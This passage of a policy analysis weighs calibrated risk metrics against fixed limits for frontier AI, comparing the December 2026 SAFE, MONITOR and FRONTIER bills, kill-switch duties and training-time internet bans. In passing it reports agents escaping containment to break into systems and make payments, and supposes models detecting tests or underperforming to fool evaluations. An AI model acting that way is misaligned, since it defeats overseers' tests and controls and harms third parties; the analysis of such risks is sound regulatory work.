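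CRTH has a better chance. Researchers could plant known faults in a model and count how many faults testers find per hour with full access, with partial access and from outside. That would give measured values for the access weights, at least for faults like the planted ones. The required number of hours would still be a guess. In the example, the developer's own testers spent 1,200 hours and got an independence weight of 0.3. A weight of 0.65 would have raised the total from 588 to 1,008 and changed the result from fail to pass.

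ARS is the easiest to measure because a regulator can run the same tests on every model. Monitoring records could show whether models with low scores break more rules in ordinary use, which would help calibrate ARS for common, minor failures. They would not establish whether a score of 0.75 is high enough to prevent a catastrophe. A model that can detect the tests could also get a high score even if it is unsafe.

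Mehta acknowledges that AI has no accounting identity to audit, and that ratios and tiers could look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. Mehta therefore proposes pilot exercises to calibrate the metrics or prove them wrong. But the planned exercises measure how quickly people sort reports, adopt fixes and contain a breach. They could improve incident response without showing whether a high ECAR is associated with more harm.

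### What each extra metric costs

In the first section's formula, a simple rule with k parameters has an added error of bias² + σ²k/n. Another parameter increases the variance by σ²/n, so it lowers the error only if it reduces the squared bias by more than that. In the earlier example, where σ² = 1 and the squared bias is 0.05, an extra parameter has to reduce the squared bias by more than 0.02 when there are 50 observations. With fewer than 20 observations, it increases the error even if it removes all of the bias.

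A metric usually has several parameters. Mehta's example has seven, not counting the weights fixed at 1, made up of three thresholds, two independence weights and two access weights. Someone would still have to decide how to score autonomy and reach and how to combine the tests behind ARS. To prevent gaming, Mehta also wants standard tables for assigning the ECAR factors, which would add more numbers.

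How a rule combines its metrics also affects its complexity. If three metrics each have a low, medium and high band, there are 27 combinations, and a regulator who wants to treat each one appropriately has to set 27 requirements. A rule that flags a model for exceeding any one threshold needs only three numbers. It doesn't account for the possibility that two moderately high scores are worse together than one very high score, but nobody has the data to say how much worse.

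Regulators can easily get a tenth capability benchmark, but it will mostly repeat the other nine because scores rise together. Measures of safeguards, permissions and access would add much more information, but there is hardly any record to calibrate them against. The case for including them therefore has to rest on knowledge of how a particular harm happens. The order's separate threshold for biology had this kind of justification. Small models trained on biological sequences can do things that a large chatbot cannot, and this was clear without a sample of past disasters. The same reasoning did not establish whether the threshold should be 10²³ or 10²⁴ operations.

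## Fixed limits and evaluation standards in the US bills of December 2026

Simple rules can be fixed limits as well as metrics. Three metrics for AI risk would need calibrating against harms that have hardly happened, but a fixed limit, such as a ban on models reaching the internet during training, needs no calibration and applies to every model alike. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, which combine fixed limits with standards that depend on evaluations.

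### Prohibiting risk and pricing it

Haldane and Madouros write that for about 30 years before the financial crisis, regulators moved from restricting risky activities towards pricing them. A capital requirement works like a price, because a bank may make almost any loan if it funds enough of the loan with capital. Haldane and Madouros thought pricing sensible when the probabilities are known. Under uncertainty they preferred prohibitions, arguing that "Thou shalt not" is less fallible than "Thou shalt provided the internal model is correct".

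Their example was the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking in the United States and lasted 60 years longer than Basel II. Survival is weak evidence that a law worked, however, and by their own account market pressure helped this one. Investors already valued the largest American banks at less than the book value of their assets, and the two biggest began to sell their brokerage businesses in the year the Act passed, so Congress was partly confirming a separation that the market had started.

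In 2012 they were already complaining that the draft Volcker rule, which bans banks from trading on their own account, had too many "commas, semi-colons and sub-clauses". The final rule of 2013 let banks go on underwriting, hedging and making markets, which means holding securities to sell to customers. But a bond that a bank holds for customers looks exactly like one it holds as a bet. Regulators therefore limited market-makers to the amount that customers could reasonably be expected to want in the near term. Banks had to estimate that amount themselves, although the ban was meant to avoid relying on their internal estimates. In 2019 the regulators agreed to presume that a trading desk complied if it stayed within suitable risk limits set by the bank itself.

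### When a cap beats a charge

Haldane and Madouros took the distinction between prices and quantities from the economist Martin Weitzman, whose 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* works out when each does better. Suppose a regulator wants AI developers to give up some of a risky activity, such as running agents with little supervision. It can cap the activity, or it can charge for each unit and let developers decide how much to give up. The regulator has to choose before it knows what giving up the activity will cost, while developers learn the cost and respond to it. On average, the charge does better than the cap by

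σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, the cost of giving up one more unit.
- C″ is the amount by which marginal cost rises with each further unit given up.
- B″ is the change in marginal benefit with each further unit given up. It is negative when the first units given up prevent the most harm, and its size is then the rate at which marginal harm rises as the activity grows.

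The cap wins when the sum in brackets is negative, which happens when marginal harm rises more steeply than marginal cost.

Suppose the regulator sets its target where giving up one more unit is expected to cost $10 million and prevent $10 million of harm. The true cost is equally likely to be $4 million higher or lower, so σ² is 16. Marginal cost rises by $2 million per unit, so C″ is 2. If the regulator charges $10 million per unit, developers give up two units more than the target when costs are low and two fewer when they are high.

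| Rise in marginal harm per unit of activity | B″ | Average advantage of the charge |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | −0.5 | $3 million |
| $2 million | −2 | 0 |
| $6 million | −6 | −$8 million |

In the first row, the charge does better because developers give up fewer units when giving them up costs more. In the last row, it does worse because the two extra units developers sometimes keep cause far more damage than developers prevent when they give up two units too many.

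This supports prohibitions, but for a different reason from the one Haldane and Madouros gave. They were worried about uncertainty over risk, while σ² measures uncertainty over cost. If the regulator's errors about harm are unrelated to its errors about cost, they make the cap and the charge worse by the same amount, so poor knowledge of how dangerous AI is does not by itself favour a cap.

However, the assumption that the two errors are unrelated is doubtful for AI. An ability that proves more valuable than expected, such as finding flaws in software, may also be more dangerous. Developers facing a charge would then keep more of the activity when it did the most harm. Suppose that in the first row marginal harm is $2 million higher when cost is $4 million higher, and $2 million lower when cost is lower. The charge's advantage of $3 million then becomes a disadvantage of $1 million.

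Nobody has measured B″ for frontier AI either, and the formula assumes that harm rises smoothly. If harm instead jumps at some level of activity, a cap just below that level works very well, but setting it slightly too high makes it nearly useless, and a regulator may not know which side of the jump its cap is on.

A charge also works only if the company can pay it. The December bill that comes closest to charging for risk would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But a company worth $20 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay at most a fifth of it. Liability therefore gives companies too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes, which the bills mainly address.

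Weitzman's result can't settle the choice between fixed limits and evaluation standards, because both are limits rather than prices. The strictness of an evaluation standard depends on test results, so the comparison depends largely on how good the tests are.

### The three bills

The bills are a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from three members of the House of Representatives, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

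| | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Condition for release | The model meets government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary does not block it | The government approves the model | The government does not block the model; no binding federal safety standards |
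| Limits on the pace of development | Possible bounds on growth in capabilities or inputs | Not directly addressed | Not directly addressed |

FRONTIER has changed since July. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the first version used California's threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later substantial modification. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that this version based duties on the developer's size and aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules. None of the December bills would override stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version, has not formally joined the new one, so SAFE is the only bill with support from both parties.

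MONITOR's licensing differs from FRONTIER's blocking power mainly when tests are inconclusive. Suppose tests clear five of ten models, show that one is dangerous and leave four in doubt. Licensing would hold back five models, including the four in doubt, while the blocking power would stop only the one shown to be dangerous. Licensing is thus a fixed limit with exceptions that developers earn through evaluations. It may also be a smaller change than it sounds. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the Trump administration's voluntary framework already amounts to licensing.

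### Sorting the provisions

Several other proposals from 2026 contain cleaner examples of fixed limits than the three main bills do. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) describes a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Representative Ro Khanna planned a ban on self-improving AI that would last until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, as reported by Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The table runs roughly from provisions that need no estimate of risk to those that depend on one:

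| Provision | Source | What someone has to determine |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ability to shut systems down | AI Kill Switch Act | Whether the shutdown works |
| No self-improving AI for now | Khanna's planned bill | What counts as self-improvement |
| Keep specified levels of human oversight | SAFE | What makes oversight meaningful |
| Stay within a bound on inputs | SAFE | How much compute or other input a developer used |
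| Stay within a bound on capability growth | SAFE | How much more capable the models have become |
| Obey an emergency order to halt | SAFE | Whether the danger justifies the order |
| Meet safety standards before deployment | SAFE | How the model performs on tests for each danger |
| Obtain approval before release | MONITOR | Whether the model is safe enough |

A halting order is a fixed limit for the company that receives it, because the company must stop and has no judgment to make. But an official first has to judge the risk. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes SAFE's emergency power as meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". An attack in progress would meet that test without any statistics, but the test is much harder to apply to a model that has scored badly on an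 evaluation and has not yet done anything.

Anthropic's draft bill shows how much the power to block a model can depend on a risk estimate. It would let the government stop the launch of a model found to pose a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Those figures set the size of the harm, but the regulator also needs to know how likely the harm must be. In the earlier example, informed guesses of the chance of severe harm from one use of a model ranged from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 50,000. Over a million uses, that is an average of 0.2 to 20 severe harms, so an official could defend either blocking or allowing the same model.

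The duty to keep a working shutdown is easier to apply because a regulator can ask for a demonstration. It also makes the other powers usable, since an order to halt achieves little if the developer cannot reliably obey it. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But no such duty can cover copies of a model whose weights the developer has published, because other people run those copies on their own computers.

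### Bounds on growth still need a measure

SAFE's most unusual clause would let CAISI, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the first bill to address the pace of development directly. A limit on growth doesn't require judging how dangerous any particular model is. The case for it rests on the more modest assumption that safety work needs time to catch up, whichever danger turns out to matter most.

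But a bound on capabilities still needs a measure of capability, and reasonable measures disagree about how fast a model has improved. Suppose the rule says that capability may at most double in a year, and a model's score on a test rises from 50% to 75%:

| Change in test score | Growth in the score | Change in the failure rate | Change in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 75% | 50% | Halves | Triple |
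| 98% to 99% | 1% | Halves | Roughly double |

In the first row, the model is well within the bound if growth is measured by its score, but exceeds the bound if growth is measured by its odds of success. Someone also has to choose the tests, and a company that trains a model hard for one benchmark can exceed the bound without making the model much more capable in general. A company could also keep measured growth low by letting a model underperform.

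As the clause is worded, CAISI requires the company to specify the bound. If companies can also choose the measure, the arrangement would resemble bank regulation after 1996, when regulators first let banks use internal models for market risk. That regime became, as Haldane and Madouros put it, "if not self-regulating, then self-calibrating". CAISI could prevent this by prescribing one measure for all companies, but it would then have to choose that measure.

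A bound on inputs is easier to check, but it is weakened by the same drift that undermined California's threshold. If a company may only double its training compute each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third, its effective compute can grow sixfold. If better methods cut it to a sixteenth, effective compute can grow 32-fold. To hold that growth to sixfold, the company would have to cut its training compute by more than 60% each year. The bound would also have to cover compute used for experiments and for AI agents doing research, or the company could shift its compute to those uses.

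The clause on human oversight may matter more. CAISI could make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The clause needs no benchmark, but much depends on how "meaningful" is defined. Someone who approves 2,000 changes in an eight-hour day spends about 14 seconds on each, yet is formally in charge of all of them. A regulator could require a minimum time per change or limit how many changes one person may approve, but this would add the kind of sub-clauses that caused problems for the Volcker rule.

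Khanna's ban has the same problem with its central term, self-improvement. METR found that AI's help with research probably explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, so a broad definition could forbid ordinary programming tools. A narrow definition that covers only research with no human input would let a company comply by having one person approve everything.

### A ban on internet access during training

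OpenAI's rule after the Hugging Face break-in uses a term that is easier to define. The company stopped its models from reaching the live internet during frontier training, whatever their test scores. An agent confined this way could not have broken into Australia's Medicare portal or paid from somebody's cryptocurrency wallet, even if OpenAI had predicted neither event.

Such a rule does not guarantee containment. The agents in OpenAI's July test and the models in the incident Irregular reported were also supposed to be offline, but containment failed in both cases. With a fixed limit, the regulator does not have to estimate risk but still has to check compliance. Checking is at least easier here, because inspectors can look for outside connections and try to make some themselves.

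The rule also means that a model learning to do research on the web has to practise on saved or simulated pages, even if it would never have misused the real ones. Whether a ban is worth this drawback depends on how well the alternative works. Suppose 100 projects use a given method, and five of them would end in a serious incident. A ban stops all 100. An evaluation that catches 80% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones would stop, on average, four of the five dangerous projects and 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones.

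The ban therefore prevents one more incident and blocks 85.5 more harmless projects. It is the better choice only if the damage from an incident is more than 85.5 times the value of a harmless project. If models recognise the tests and the hit rate falls to 40%, the ban prevents three more incidents and the threshold drops to 28.5 times. Weak evaluations strengthen the case for fixed limits, so critics who object to bans weaken their own argument when they also object to the quality of the tests.

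Cutting off internet access during training probably passes this test easily. Harmless projects lose little value by using saved pages instead. A ban on AI-assisted research would sacrifice far more value, because it would stop work that developers cannot easily do in another way, including work on safety. A ban on fully automated research is harder to judge, since both the value lost and the harm prevented may be very large.

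A fixed limit also covers different dangers only to the extent that they arise in the same way. Confining models during training reduces the risk of break-ins and of losing control of a model before release, but it doesn't stop a customer from later using the finished model to design a pathogen. Lawmakers could add more prohibitions, but for biological misuse they would soon need to specify which requests, data or abilities they meant.

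A company can also drop its own rule when it becomes inconvenient. If live internet access makes training more effective, a developer that gives it up may fall behind one that doesn't. A law that binds both could remove that disadvantage. OpenAI has already shown that at least one large developer can follow the rule, which gives lawmakers a head start similar to the one the banks gave Congress in 1933.

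### Standards for each danger

The European Union has taken the most detailed approach. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models, names four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, a company defines tiers of risk, evaluates the model, leaves a safety margin for what the evaluations may have missed, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

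Even its deadlines for reporting incidents vary with the type of incident. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California's SB 53 has a general deadline of 15 days.

This structure fits the dangers much better than a single number can. A company can define a biological tier by how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, and a loss-of-control tier by whether the model can evade monitoring. But four dangers with three tiers each would need 12 definitions, plus the safety margins. Companies write the tiers themselves, so two companies could place equally dangerous models in different tiers. An outsider would have to compare the definitions to interpret the results.

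SAFE's government-set standards would solve the problem of inconsistent tiers, but they would move the calibration from companies to a regulator that also has no record of catastrophes to calibrate against. The regulator's one advantage would be that its evaluators could run the same tests inside every company and compare the models.

Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If developers release ten frontier models a year, 15 would appear in the meantime. A compute-based standard would also go out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the traditional estimate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP on the day the law passed would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the standards began to apply. If it falls 16-fold a year, the lower of MIRI's estimates, the same capability would take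 about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Test-based standards could avoid this problem. The regulator could spend most of the 18 months building tests and set the pass marks near the end, using the newest models. Companies would then have little notice of the marks they had to meet, and the regulator would have to repeat the process for every new generation of models. The delay is easier to justify as time to hire and train evaluators than as time to find the right numbers, which may still be unavailable after 18 months.

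SAFE would make emergency halting orders available almost immediately, evidently because powers that need less preparation can start sooner. For the same reason, the bill could also bring in a duty to maintain a shutdown capability and rules on containment early. The executive branch has moved much faster on external audits. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

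### From principles to rules

Lawmakers' third option is to state a broad duty and leave the details until later. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett and colleagues, 2024) recommended starting this way. "AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol is a specific rule. Rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better when the regulator does not know exactly what conduct it wants. The paper also advised regulators to watch closely how developers applied the principles and urgently build up their own expertise. Requirements would probably become more specific over time.

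A principle is short, but it is not a simple rule in the sense of having few parameters. Inspectors and courts still have to decide what "safe" means for a particular model, so they supply the detail that the statute leaves out. That can work well if the inspectors have good judgement. Haldane and Madouros wanted fewer, more experienced bank supervisors for this reason, though they admitted that hardly any existing supervisors had worked through a full crisis cycle. No AI inspector has seen an AI catastrophe, so experience would have to come from smaller incidents.

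Lawmakers have followed the 2024 advice only loosely. SB 53 makes large developers write and follow their own safety frameworks, which is close to the recommended first stage. In September 2026 Senate negotiators drafted a bill that combined a duty of care, which is a principle, with a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). SAFE goes further towards rules by having the government set the standards.

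The urgent build-up of expertise has gone less well. CAISI's whole budget of about $10 million a year would pay for five evaluators at each of five companies, if each evaluator cost $400,000 a year with support and equipment. They would have to test each model before the company used it internally and again before release, and SAFE would need a good deal more funding for that.

The paper's recommendations rested partly on the assumption that developers are best placed to improve safety practices. The record since then is mixed. OpenAI missed warning signs in May and then designed a stricter containment rule than any legislature had, so developers may be good at inventing safeguards but unreliable at adopting them in time. That favours letting companies try new practices and soon requiring the ones that work.

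Knowledge has also grown unevenly since 2024. Regulators learned a lot from the 2026 incidents about how agents escape from tests, but little about what score on a biology evaluation should stop a release. Containment may therefore be ready for a specific rule, while biological misuse still needs a broad duty and close supervision. *From Principles to Rules* allowed for this by saying that the right level of detail may differ between requirements.
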